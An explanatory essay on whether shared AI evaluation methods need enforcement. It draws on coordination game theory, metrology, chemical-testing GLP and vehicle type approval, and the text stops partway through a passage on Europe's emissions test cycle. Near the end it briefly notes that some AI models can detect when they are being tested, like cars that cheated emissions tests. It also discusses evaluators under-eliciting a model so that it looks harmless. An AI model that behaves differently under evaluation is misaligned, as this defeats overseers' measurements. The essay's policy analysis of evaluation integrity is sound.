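# Shared AI Evaluation Methods and Safety Terminology: Does International Convergence Enforce Itself?

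## Coordination, collaboration and the claim that shared AI tests need no enforcement

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks that testers give to an AI model or system to measure what it can do or how it behaves. AI companies, governments and private firms all run them, for example to find out whether a model could help someone break into a computer network. Since 2024, a group of governments has been trying to run these tests in the same way and to use the same words for the risks. No treaty requires this, and nobody has the power to punish a government that stops. According to one theory of international relations, governments will keep using a shared method without enforcement, because any government that abandons it alone makes itself worse off.

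In the autumn of 2024, the American and British governments' AI safety institutes used different methods to test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes "separate but complementary tests". The American team gave the model 40 public hacking challenges, and it solved 32.5% of them, while the best comparison model solved 35%. The British team used its own 47 challenges, most of them unpublished, which experts had sorted by difficulty. The new model solved 36% of those at the "cybersecurity apprentice" level, while the best comparison model solved 29%. The new model therefore looked slightly worse at hacking than models already on the market in the American tests, but slightly better in the British ones.

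Nobody made a mistake, and the disagreement may not be real. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives the number of tasks behind each figure. The American gap is a single task, 13 solved against 14, and the British gap is about one task, five against four out of 14. Treating each task as either solved or failed gives a standard error of roughly 7 percentage points for the American score and 13 for the British. The larger problem, which even thousands more tasks would not fix, is that one score is a share of one collection and the other is a share of one difficulty band in a different collection, so neither can be converted into the other.

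Agreeing on the tasks would not have been enough either. Scores also depend on elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows the level of ability it is meant to measure. Both institutes ran trial versions of their tests, read through the results for problems that held the model back, and fixed them before running the full set. Teams that put different amounts of effort into this can get different scores from identical tasks. Scores also depend on how successes are counted. Both institutes counted a hacking task as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. A model with a one-in-ten chance on each independent attempt scores 10% with one attempt and about 65% with ten.

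By July 2026 the same two governments were publishing a single set of figures. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32% on a public set of 41 exploit-writing tasks and reached, on average, step 17 of 32 in an attack on a simulated company network.

### Who runs the tests and who writes the standards

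Developers test their own models and occasionally each other's. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites a pilot in which Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and lists comparability and auditability among the benefits of common technical standards. Private evaluators, both companies and non-profits, test models under agreements with developers or governments.

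Governments mostly work through specialised institutes. The UK AI Security Institute (the UK institute) was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its American counterpart (the US centre) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It also began as an AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, the Secretary of Commerce re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Ten government members, including the UK and the US, founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network) in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three published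 joint testing exercises, the last in July 2025. The members have continued to meet, and the UK institute reports a session in Seoul in July 2026 on best practice in evaluation.

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) introduces readers in the AI field to the older organisations that produce formal standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have run a joint committee on information technology since 1987. By 2019 it had published about 3,000 standards, including the JPEG image format. The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, produced the standards for Ethernet and Wi-Fi. The International Telecommunication Union, a treaty organisation, has historically covered telecommunications. ISO and IEEE standards are voluntary in themselves, but laws, trade rules and purchasing contracts can make them mandatory.

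### Three games with two governments

The theory dates from the early 1980s, when political scientists were asking how states cooperate without a world government. Arthur Stein's *Coordination and collaboration* (1982) distinguishes two problems. In a "dilemma of common interests", each state acts sensibly for itself, but all of them end up with an outcome they like less than another they could have reached. To avoid this they need collaboration, which requires monitoring for cheating and some means of securing compliance. In a "dilemma of common aversions", the states want to avoid a particular outcome, such as two aircraft following different rules in the same airspace, and have more than one way to avoid it. They need only coordination, which Stein writes "is self-enforcing and can be reached through the use of conventions".

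Small payoff tables make the difference exact. Two governments each choose test method A or B. In each cell, the first number is Government 1's payoff and the second is Government 2's. An equilibrium is a cell where neither government would do better by switching methods if the other kept its choice.

In pure coordination, neither cares which method wins as long as both use it.

| | Government 2 uses A | Government 2 uses B |
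|---|---|---|
| Government 1 uses A | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Government 1 uses B | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both governments use method A, switching to B alone would reduce either government's payoff from 3 to 0. Both using A is therefore an equilibrium, and by the same reasoning so is both using B. If they use different methods, either government can gain 3 by switching to the other's method, so neither of those outcomes is stable.

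The philosopher David Lewis, whose *Convention* (1969) Stein draws on, set a stricter standard for such a cell. In what he called a coordination equilibrium, no party can make itself or the other better off by moving alone. Both matching cells meet this standard, because a government that moves away hurts its partner as well as itself, so neither has reason to want the other to move.

The table doesn't show which method to pick. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the usual answer in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which is that people converge on a focal point, the option each expects the others to pick. Schelling asked a group of people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they could not communicate beforehand. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. For AI tests, the natural focal point is a public benchmark that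 every evaluator already knows, whether or not it is the best one.

Now let each government have a favourite, say because its own experts built it.

| | Government 2 uses A | Government 2 uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Government 1 uses A | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Government 1 uses B | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

When both governments use A, Government 2 would prefer that both used B. But neither government switches alone, because Government 2's payoff would fall from 2 to 0 and Government 1's from 4 to 0. Both using B is also an equilibrium for the same reasons, with the roles reversed. These outcomes are as stable as before, even though the two governments now prefer different ones.

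Both governments can lose from this if each picks a method at random and neither can predict the other's choice. The probabilities have to leave both indifferent between the methods, and with these payoffs each government picks its own favourite two times in three. They match with probability 2 × (2/3) × (1/3) = 4/9, so they end up with different methods more often than not. Each expects a payoff of 4/3, less than the 2 it would have got by giving in at the start.

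The prisoner's dilemma is different. Suppose both sides have agreed on A, a demanding test, and B is a lenient test that makes their home companies look good.

| | Government 2 uses A | Government 2 uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Government 1 uses A | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Government 1 uses B | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Government 2 keeps to A, Government 1 gets 3 by keeping to A and 4 by defecting to B. If Government 2 defects, Government 1 gets 0 by keeping to A and 1 by defecting. The same holds for Government 2, so each does better by defecting whatever the other does, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose B. Each then gets 1, but would have got 3 if both had kept to A.

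Governments can sustain cooperation if the game is repeated. Suppose each government responds to a single defection by defecting in every later round, and values the next round at a fraction *d* of the present one. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − *d*). Defecting is worth 4 now and 1 in every later round, or 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperating is therefore worth at least as much as defecting when *d* is at least 1/3. Lisa Martin (1992), in *Interests, power, and multilateralism*, notes that results of this kind require the parties to care about the future and their threats to retaliate to be credible.

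Some economists, including Lester Telser, would call that arrangement self-enforcing. Stein would not, and Stein's narrower usage is the one that matters for AI tests. In this sense, an agreement enforces itself only if the departure itself immediately harms the party that leaves, without anyone having to retaliate.

### When convergence enforces itself

Convergence enforces itself only while every party would lose more by being incompatible with the others than it would gain by going its own way.

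The tables determine *c* − *g*. When both governments start on A, it is 3 for each in pure coordination, 4 for Government 1 and 2 for Government 2 with rival favourites, and −1 for each in the prisoner's dilemma. The same governments, with the same test, can move from one game to another if *c* or *g* changes.

This condition is hard to meet for every party, because each party's *c* depends on who else is still taking part. A network effect is the rise in a method's or tool's value to each user as more others use it. When a large user leaves, the remaining users lose some of their reason to stay, and *c* may fall below *g* for a party that was previously content.

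Switching costs also keep parties from leaving a shared method. A switching cost is the money, time and work needed to move from one method or tool to another. For a testing team, that means rewriting tasks, retraining staff and running old models again. Lock-in occurs when parties keep a shared choice because the cost of switching alone is too high, even where a better option exists. So *c* > *g* means that a shared test is stable, whether or not it is a good test.

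The theory has nothing to explain if every government would choose method A even with no one else using it. In that case, *g* is zero or less, and governments converge only because they want the same thing. Stein suspected that the common calendar might be an example. The same concern reasonably applies to AI tests, since two institutes might adopt the same public benchmark only because it was free and ready to use.

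### Staying, agreeing and lasting

People who call coordination "easy" tend to conflate three distinct claims: that nobody wants to leave an agreement once it exists, that the parties will find it easy to reach one, and that it will survive when their interests change. The condition *c* > *g* means only the first.

The game in which states favour different methods supports the claim that they will keep to a shared method, but not the claim that they will readily agree on one. James Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, made this point against older literature that had treated the choice of telecommunications standards as an example of easier cooperation. Fearon argued that states nearly always have to bargain over terms before they can worry about keeping them, and that a durable agreement gives them more reason to hold out for good terms because they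 will live with the result for longer. By that logic, a method that enforces itself is worth fighting over. The US centre's published mandate is consistent with this argument. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* includes among its tasks to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards", where SI means super intelligence, which suggests that the US government cares which method is adopted. Bargaining power therefore does much to determine whose method that is.

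The same table shows how an agreement can fail to last. When both governments use method A, Government 2 gets 2. A new domestic law then makes method B worth an extra 2.5 to Government 2, whatever Government 1 does. Government 2 now gets 2.5 from using B alone, so it switches. Government 1 would get 0 from using A alone and 2 from joining Government 2 on B, so it follows. The agreement on A has ended, but the governments have converged again on B. If Government 1 has passed its own law adding 2.5 to its payoff from A, however, it stays on A, because using A alone gives it 2.5 and joining Government 2 on B gives it only 2. The governments then use different methods, and nothing in the game brings them back together.

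Duncan Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, criticized a "mistaken tendency" to treat the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of cooperation. He argued that coordination games and prisoner's dilemmas lead to regimes that differ in their institutions, stability and ability to adapt. Martin argued that multilateral institutions, which have the same rules for all members, are a workable and efficient answer to coordination problems, but that collaboration problems call for something else. Martin also held that the kind of game determines which outside shocks an arrangement is vulnerable to. None of the three authors, then, claims that a coordination regime will last regardless of outside events.

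### From telephones to AI tests

Writers on AI use "coordination" and "collaboration" loosely, which can easily confuse someone reading several papers. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) uses "collaboration" to mean several parties jointly pursuing a shared goal, which includes the joint American and British model test. In Stein's vocabulary, the same test looks much more like coordination. The classification depends on the payoffs, whatever term an author uses.

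Cihon applied this distinction to AI standards most explicitly. With "network standards", parties gain from using what others use, just as a telephone becomes more useful when it can reach more people. Institutions may have to establish such a standard, but no one has to police it, because "the harmony of interests obviates enforcement". "Enforced standards" deal with harms that fall on other people. A business has reason to ignore a pollution standard unless an outside body gives it an incentive to comply. Cihon's example is ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management. By 2017 firms had obtained more than 360,000 ISO 14001 certificates, largely for their reputation with regulators, at a cost that could exceed $100,000 per facility. Cihon acknowledged in a footnote that one party may gain more than another from a network standard.

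Cihon lists terminology and testing methods among the things a product standard can define, but does not classify AI evaluations as a coordination or a collaboration problem. Cihon considers a standard for safety in basic AI research, which would need enforcement, unlikely to appear without a concerted effort by the field.

Later work has mostly made parts of the argument. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), co-authored by Snidal, similarly separates the task of coordinating regulation so that it obstructs innovation less from the task of managing the global externalities of dangerous capabilities. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026), a law essay, sorts AI issues by the type of cooperation or coordination problem they pose and recommends narrow regimes for separate problems, with armed conflict as its example. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance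 2026* (2026) puts coordinated model evaluation first in its list of measures because it would yield "comparable, interpretable and reviewable risk evidence".

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that developers do not want to tailor access for each institute, hand over the same information repeatedly, or undergo repeated tests that produce the same evidence.

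There is a good case that shared tests need no enforcement. A score is more useful when it can be compared with others. An institute that drops the common method loses that comparison and has to write and debug its tasks alone, and developers who dislike special arrangements may be slower to give it access. It also seems to have little to gain by leaving. Obeying a pollution rule costs a factory money every day, whereas a test method by itself obliges nobody to withdraw a model or add a safeguard. Nor can a government leave in secret and keep the benefits, as a polluter can, because its scores stop being comparable as soon as its method differs. On this view, *c* is large and *g* is close to zero, so enforcement would be unnecessary.

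The step about secrecy is doubtful. An institute can run the agreed tasks but put little effort into elicitation, and its low score will wrongly look comparable to everyone else's. Someone who wants a model to appear harmless could therefore cheat while keeping the benefits of the common method. Publishing the full set-up would expose this, but publication has drawbacks, including the risk that the tasks end up in a model's training data.

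The value of *g* also depends on what is at stake in the result. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) discusses laboratories that might open their safety claims to hostile replication, in which outsiders try to reproduce a result and break it. A laboratory that accepts this alone falls behind its competitors in funding, hiring and market position, which the paper calls "a classic coordination failure". Whether it is one depends on what a laboratory would do if all the others had already accepted. If it would still get ahead by dropping out, as the paper's stress on speed suggests, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, and agreement on the norms will not be enough to sustain them. The paper's remedies, which include regulation, procurement rules and money for replication, are the kind that a collaboration problem needs.

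Chatham House (2026), the London foreign-policy institute, is more pessimistic. It argues that the political economy of AI makes international coordination "close to impossible", since the United States and China put national advantage first, middle powers are falling further behind, and international institutions lack both enforcement power and technical capacity. This argument is about cases where *g* is large, and it applies most strongly to agreements that would restrain someone. It applies less to two allied institutes choosing a common set of hacking tasks. Still, Chatham House also observes that allies as well as rivals disagree over basic facts, which is a reason to doubt that measurement will stay clear of politics.

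The telephone comparison overstates the case for self-enforcement. A telephone that can reach no other telephone is useless, so *c* is nearly all of its value. But an institute whose test nobody else uses still learns something about the model, and may learn more than it would by repeating another institute's test. In 2024 the British team kept most of its hacking tasks private, partly to reduce the risk that models had already been trained on them. That is a legitimate reason for going one's own way, and it counts towards *g* along with the selfish ones.

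## Units of measurement and chemical safety tests

Weights and measures are a closer precedent for AI tests than telephones are, because a measurement is useful even to someone who never shares it. A farmer with a homemade measuring rod can still mark out a field, but will have trouble ordering wire from a supplier who uses a different rod. Governments have worked on this problem for about 150 years for length and mass, and for more than 40 years on a similar problem with the safety tests they require for chemicals. In both cases, getting people to use the same method took very little enforcement, but getting them to rely on each other's results took inspections, published comparisons and, for chemicals, a legal duty.

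### The metre and the yard

Seventeen states signed the Metre Convention in Paris in May 1875. They agreed to pay for a joint laboratory just outside the city, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), which would keep a standard metre and kilogram and check each country's copies against them. The Convention did not require anyone to use metric units, and it set no penalty for countries that ignored them. Anyone can use the metre without helping to maintain it, so each government has some temptation to let the others pay. The members do enforce payment, and they have excluded states that fell years behind.

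The United States was one of the seventeen. In 1893 Thomas Mendenhall, the official in charge of American weights and measures, defined the yard as 3600/3937 of a metre and the pound as a fraction of the kilogram. American rulers and scales have depended on metric standards ever since, but Americans still buy cloth by the yard and meat by the pound.

The theory can explain this, because for Americans at home *c* (the loss from being incompatible) was smaller than *g* (the gain from going their own way). Once the yard had an exact metric value, anyone could convert, so Americans lost little in their dealings with metric countries by using yards at home. There was always some loss, however. In 1999, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter after a contractor's software gave thruster data in pound-force seconds and NASA's navigators read the numbers as newton-seconds. But such losses have never looked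 large next to the cost of changing every road sign and machine shop in the country.

The 1893 decision is imperfect evidence for the theory because the new metre bars were also better standards than the old American yard bars, so the United States might have adopted them even if nobody else had. A cleaner case came in 1959, when six English-speaking countries agreed on a yard of exactly 0.9144 metres. The American yard had been longer than the British one by nearly four parts in a million, enough to bother makers of precision parts. No country left the agreement, even though nobody policed it. However, American land surveyors kept the 1893 foot until the end of 2022. It differs from the newer foot by only two parts in a million, but at two million feet from a map's origin, that moves a point by four feet.

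Two AI institutes that use different tests are worse off than two countries that define the yard differently, because no formula converts a score on one hacking test into a score on the other.

### Comparing the laboratories

Regulators who shared a unit still had to decide whose measurements to believe. BIPM (2015) recounts that they wanted measurements traceable to their own national institute through an unbroken chain of calibrations. This became a nuisance as trade grew, since a certificate from a competent foreign laboratory might not count.

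In October 1999 the directors of 38 countries' national metrology institutes, the laboratories that maintain each country's measurement standards, signed a mutual recognition agreement to deal with this. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts test results or approvals produced in another. The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), which supervises the BIPM, drew up the agreement. CIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999) contains two separate commitments. The first is to recognise how closely the institutes' standards agree, and the second is to recognise the certificates that other institutes issue. An institute may accept the first without the second.

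The evidence comes from key comparisons. In a typical one, the participating institutes take turns measuring the same object, such as a steel block or an electrical resistor, and each reports a value and an uncertainty before seeing the others' results. The organisers then work out a reference value, usually from the institutes' measurements. Each institute's "degree of equivalence" is its deviation from that value and the uncertainty of the deviation. A public database lists every result under the institute's name.

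Suppose several institutes measure a block that should be 100 millimetres long. The reference value is 50 nanometres more than that, with an uncertainty of 15 nanometres (all uncertainties here are 95% ranges). Institute A reports an excess of 40 nanometres and Institute B an excess of 130, and both claim an uncertainty of 30. If the errors are independent, each institute's deviation from the reference value has an uncertainty of √(30² + 15²), or about 34 nanometres. Institute A's deviation is only 10 nanometres, well within that range. Institute B's is 80, so its claim to measure within 30 nanometres looks wrong. It would have had to claim an uncertainty of at least about 79 nanometres for its result to be consistent with the reference value.

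Institute B can look for the fault and fix it. If the deviation persists, it has to either withdraw the service from the list of capabilities that other institutes recognise or declare a larger uncertainty for it. It can stay in the arrangement, but the other institutes will no longer recognise the service at the precision it originally claimed.

A comparison shows only what a laboratory can do when it knows that others will check its results. The arrangement therefore also requires each institute to have a way to assure the quality of its everyday work, and peers may visit to examine its procedures. *International recognition* describes successful comparisons and "rigorous peer review" as conditions of recognition.

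None of this has legal force. The signatories accepted that the arrangement creates "no rights, liabilities or obligations that will have binding effects", and any of them can leave. It has still grown, and the Working Group on the CIPM MRA Review's *Recommendations from the Working Group on the Implementation and Operation* (2016) counted almost 1,400 comparisons and more than 24,000 recognised capabilities. By January 2021 it covered 258 institutes, according to BIPM's *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021).

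The absence of penalties does not show that the whole arrangement enforces itself. An institute that abandoned metric standards would hurt itself at once, because its certificates would mean nothing abroad. But an institute that overstated its precision would win customers until somebody checked. Key comparisons are that check, and they work because other institutes respond to the results. Honest reporting is therefore not self-enforcing in Stein's narrow sense, although the enforcement is mild and takes few resources. CIPM also described the arrangement's purpose as extending confidence that already existed to a large extent, an advantage the much younger AI institutes cannot take for granted.

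### Invented data

Chemical regulators learned about dishonest reporting through bad experience. A company that wants to sell a drug or a pesticide often pays a contract laboratory to test it on animals, then sends the results to the regulator. In the 1970s the largest private laboratory in the United States was Industrial Bio-Test. Rosner and Markowitz's *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It* puts its output at about 22,000 toxicology studies, 35% to 40% of all tests done in the country's private laboratories.

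Many of those studies were worthless. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had begun inspecting laboratories because it doubted the data it was receiving. *35 Years of GLP in Germany* recounts that inspectors found poor planning, untrained staff, missing records and fraud. Some laboratories had replaced dead animals without recording it, or altered data to match the final report. Industrial Bio-Test and the drug company G.D. Searle were the most notorious cases. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved some pesticides based on Industrial Bio-Test's data, and many of those products then needed lengthy retesting, as the EPA acknowledged when it announced its own laboratory rules. In October 1983 a federal court in Chicago convicted three former Industrial Bio-Test officials of mail fraud and making false statements to the government.

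No agreement on test methods would have prevented this, because a laboratory that invents its data can still report that it followed the approved method. Inventing data saves the laboratory the cost of the experiment, and a client hoping for approval has little reason to complain about a favorable result.

The FDA responded with Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rules, which it proposed in 1976 and brought into force in June 1979. The rules cover how a laboratory plans a study, looks after the animals, records what happens and keeps the records, so that an inspector can later reconstruct what the staff did. They do not specify which experiment to run. An American-led group of experts used the FDA's text as the starting point for an international version, which it wrote for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries.

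### The duty to accept foreign data

The OECD adopted its Mutual Acceptance of Data system in 1981. The system combines Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) with the OECD Test Guidelines, which describe the experiments. Under the guideline for acute toxicity in fish, for instance, a laboratory exposes fish to several concentrations of a chemical for 96 hours and estimates the concentration that kills half of them.

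The OECD's 1981 decision legally bound members to accept data that another member had produced under the Test Guidelines and GLP, but only recommended that they use the guidelines and GLP in their own testing. The recommendation was enough in practice, as most countries have copied the guidelines and GLP into their national regulations, word for word or with minor changes, according to an OECD case study.

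The companies that pay for chemical safety tests want to sell abroad, and foreign regulators may not accept data from tests that don't follow the common method. This gives companies a reason to use it, but only because regulators must accept data from tests that do. If regulators could reject foreign studies at will, a company would gain much less by following the common method. The self-enforcing part of the system therefore depends on the part that governments had to make binding.

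The temptation to defect arises when a regulator has to accept foreign studies. Refusing them protects its domestic laboratories from competition and avoids blame for trusting a bad laboratory abroad, while its country's exporters still benefit if other regulators keep accepting their data. The regulator may also have honest doubts about the studies, since the Industrial Bio-Test scandal gave it good reason to ask who was overseeing laboratories in the other country.

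The OECD responded by making the duty to accept a study conditional. According to the OECD's *Guidance Document for Receiving Authorities on the Review of the GLP Status* (2019), the study must follow the Test Guidelines and GLP, a national monitoring programme must have inspected the laboratory, and the OECD must have evaluated that programme and found it satisfactory. A Government of Canada summary traces the link between acceptance and monitoring to a further OECD act of 1989, which limited the original duty to countries that set up monitoring authorities.

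Most national authorities inspect each laboratory every two to three years and audit some of its studies. They share the outcomes through a password-protected website, where a regulator in another country can look up the laboratory behind a study. Guidance for regulators warns them to be wary of reports that claim only to follow "the spirit of GLP". Inspectors from other countries evaluate each national programme every ten years. The OECD also encourages companies to report any country that rejects a valid study, and relies on peer pressure to get governments to comply.

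Countries outside the OECD can join the system, but the OECD requires a candidate to accept data from existing participants while it is still building its own inspection programme. Those participants don't have to accept the candidate's data until a team of three experts has visited, the other participants have approved the programme and the country has become a full member. Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand have all gone through this process. Their willingness to accept such unequal terms suggests that they value access to the system a good deal.

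EconoTimes' *MHRA May Review Non-OECD Non-Clinical Data in Individual Trial Applications* (2026) reports that the British medicines regulator still expects non-clinical data from the OECD system but may consider data from outside it in particular cases.

### What the chemical system saves

The OECD's latest estimate, from 2019, is that its chemical safety programme saves governments and industry just over €309 million a year. About two thirds of the gross savings come from pesticides. Companies told the OECD in a 2018 survey that a full set of tests for one new pesticide costs about €21.5 million. The OECD assumes 11 new pesticides a year, each sold in an average of 3.5 regions of the world. Testing each pesticide once costs €236.5 million a year.

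The OECD then asked what would happen if each region had developed slightly different methods. It estimated from the survey answers that regulators would reject 35% of the data from other regions, so companies would have to repeat that share of the tests in the other 2.5 regions. The extra cost would be 2.5 × 0.35 × €236.5 million, or about €207 million. Similar calculations for industrial chemicals and disinfectants, plus small savings on paperwork, bring the total to €318 million. Running the programme costs about €8 million.

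The assumed 35% rejection rate is the weak point, because nobody can observe how regulators would behave without the system, and the companies surveyed benefit from the system. If regulators would reject only 10% of foreign data, the pesticide saving would fall to about €59 million. The OECD considers its figure conservative because it thinks regulators would be unlikely to accept as much as 65% of the data from methods that differ from their own. The OECD also left out the value of getting products to market sooner, which industry sources thought might be just as large.

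The more important gap here is in the cost figure, which covers the OECD's staff and delegates' time and travel for meetings, but not what national inspectorates spend on visiting laboratories or what laboratories spend on complying. The estimate is good evidence that common tests are worth having, but it does not measure the cost of enforcing them.

There is another drawback, which is harder to put in euros. *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* criticises American and European regulators for giving special prominence to two industry-funded studies of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, that followed GLP, and much less weight to many independently replicated studies that did not. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009), in *Good Laboratory Practices*, defended that criticism by pointing out that GLP was meant to make fraud less likely through better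 record-keeping, not to test whether an experiment was any good. A laboratory can keep immaculate records of an experiment too insensitive to find anything. If the critics are right about bisphenol A, this is a case of lock-in.

### Why AI tests are harder

Since 1983, physicists have defined the metre as the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. That distance does not change over time, and twenty laboratories can measure the same steel block without damaging it. AI tests, however, become less useful over time. Once the best models solve nearly all the tasks in a test, evaluators can no longer use it to distinguish between them, a problem they call saturation. Tasks also leak into training data, after which a model may score well because it has already seen the answers.

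A metrologist can therefore publish a full procedure without spoiling the next comparison, whereas an AI evaluator who publishes a test's tasks shortens the time it remains useful. The constant need for new tests also weakens lock-in, because governments have to agree on each replacement and can reopen the argument about whose method to use.

The institutes have begun to run joint tests of the same AI models, roughly as laboratories in a key comparison measure the same steel block. Copying the rest of the procedure would be risky. Measurements of a block can err in either direction, so a reference value drawn from many laboratories is a sensible guide, though CIPM concedes that it is "not necessarily the best" approximation. Weak elicitation, by contrast, makes a model look less capable than it is. If nine institutes make little effort and a tenth gets the model to do something dangerous,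 the tenth is probably right even though it is the outlier. A rule that made outliers withdraw their claims would penalize the best evaluator. High scores need checking too, because leaked tasks inflate them, but averaging the scores is a poor substitute for finding out why they differ.

Chemicals also cannot detect a test, whereas some AI models can and carmakers have sold cars that could. Chemicals change little between inspections. An OECD evaluation every ten years is adequate for a programme that oversees toxicology laboratories, and the OECD could postpone all its visits for 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic. An AI developer may release several generations of models between two routine laboratory inspections.

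The chemical system also depends on laws that require safety data before a company may sell its product. These laws make repeated testing expensive, so industry has strongly supported mutual acceptance. AI developers who dislike repeated tests have a similar interest, but a duty to accept foreign results helps them little in a country that requires no results.

Good Laboratory Practice may be the easiest part of chemical safety testing to apply to AI, because it governs records and does not depend on any particular test. An inspector could check how many attempts and which tools an evaluator gave a model, and whether the transcripts match the published score, even after the test had become too easy to be useful.

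## Vehicle emissions tests

Governments have tried to do for cars what they did for chemicals. Since 1958, a growing group of countries has approved cars under common United Nations regulations and accepted one another's approvals. The United States has mostly stayed outside this system and kept its own rules, at a cost that carmakers estimate at billions of dollars a year. European governments shared a test for exhaust emissions, but over the years cars' results improved much more on the test than on the road.

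### Two agreements

The 1958 agreement, made in Geneva under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), is based on type approval. A manufacturer submits a model, or a part such as a headlamp, to a government authority, which must approve the type before it goes on sale. According to UNECE's *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* (2019), every other country that applies the same UN regulation must then accept that approval. Countries choose which regulations to apply and can drop one with a year's notice. The United Nations counts 60 parties to the agreement.

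Under American safety law, by contrast, manufacturers certify that their own cars comply. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration pays outside laboratories to check some of the cars afterwards, but it doesn't approve any in advance.

The members amended the 1958 agreement in 1995, and OICA's *The 58 Agreement* (2015), from the international carmakers' association, confirms that the agreement now recognises self-certification as an alternative to type approval. VDA's *Harmonization of conditions for approval*, a page from the German carmakers' association, therefore overstates the case when it describes the United States as "fundamentally barred" because the two systems are incompatible. The remaining obstacle is the duty to accept foreign approvals. If the United States adopted a UN regulation under the agreement, it would have to admit cars approved by authorities that it does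 not supervise. It would also have to settle who is responsible when an approved car turns out to be unsafe, which is fairly clear when the manufacturer has certified the car itself.

A second agreement, the United Nations' 1998 *Agreement Concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles*, avoids the problem by leaving out mutual recognition, so a pass in one country doesn't count in another. Its parties agree on global technical regulations by consensus, and each then puts them through its own rule-making process. A country can end up with a stricter version, a looser one or none at all. The agreement has 40 parties, and the United States was the first to sign.

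Self-certification cannot be the whole explanation, because it applies only to safety. For exhaust emissions, the EPA has to certify a model before anyone can sell it, largely on the basis of the manufacturer's own tests. That is much closer to the European system, yet the US and Europe still use different driving cycles and limits.

### What two systems cost

The best-known estimate of the cost of divergent safety rules comes from the Center for Automotive Research's *Potential Cost Savings and Additional Benefits of Convergence of Safety Regulations* (2016), which the American carmakers' alliance commissioned. It puts the cost at $3.3 billion to $4.2 billion in 2014, at least twice what the industry paid in tariffs on cars crossing the Atlantic.

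The researchers counted 172 groups of models on sale in both markets. Using data from five companies, they assumed that each group needed an extra $10 million to $15 million a year for engineering and tooling, or $1.7 billion to $2.6 billion in total. Extra parts, at $200 for each car that needed them, make up the rest. The fixed cost per car is highest for models with small sales. Adapting a European model that sells 10,000 cars a year in the United States would cost at least $12 million, or $1,200 a car, and a manufacturer may reasonably decide not to do it.

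These figures leave out emissions rules. Many manufacturers told the researchers that emissions could account for half or more of the total cost of complying with the other region's rules. If that were true across the industry, the full cost would be at least double these figures, but the estimate comes from interviews and nobody measured it. Freund and Oliver (2015), in *Gains from Convergence in US and EU Auto Regulations*, considered emissions rules less of a burden than safety rules, because a carmaker can build one car that meets the stricter limit in each case. Some safety rules contradict each other, so no single car can satisfy both.

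Freund and Oliver also estimated how joining the 1958 agreement affected countries' car trade. They compared each new member's trade with existing members to its trade with similar countries outside the agreement, and found that joining raised trade by more than 20%. Most of the countries in the data are European, so the effect on transatlantic trade could be quite different.

The researchers found no sign that either region's rules produce safer roads. The EU had 15.8 road deaths per 100,000 vehicles and the United States had 13.6, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the rules are equivalent, since death rates also depend on roads, speed limits and how far people drive.

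The two systems remain separate despite the cost because carmakers and their customers bear most of it, while regulators would have to make the changes. A regulator that adopted the other side's rules would have to rewrite its standards and answer for any death that the old ones might have prevented. This resembles the earlier example in which each government has a domestic law favouring its own method. If one government switched to the other's method, their combined payoff would rise from 5 to 8.5, but its own would fall from 2.5 to 2, so neither will switch unless the other compensates it.

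Trade negotiators can offer that kind of compensation. In the European Commission's *Joint Statement* (2025), part of a wider trade deal, the United States and the EU "intend to accept and provide mutual recognition to each other's standards" for cars. The European Transport Safety Council objected the same day. Its *Mutual recognition deal with U.S. will cost lives on Europe's roads* (2025) points to life-saving technologies that Europe requires, such as automated emergency braking. Fogel's *Why American Vehicles Like The F-150 May Soon Be Unwelcome In Europe* (2026) reported that by June 2026 the EU was considering changes that could make it harder to import full-size American pickup trucks.

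### The laboratory and the road

Until 2017, European authorities measured emissions and fuel consumption with the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), a test specified in UN regulations under the 1958 agreement. In a laboratory, a driver drove a car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds for 1,180 seconds, covering about 11 kilometres at an average of 34 kilometres an hour. The urban part dated from 1970 and was very gentle. In one stretch, the driver had 26 seconds to get from a standstill to 50 kilometres an hour.

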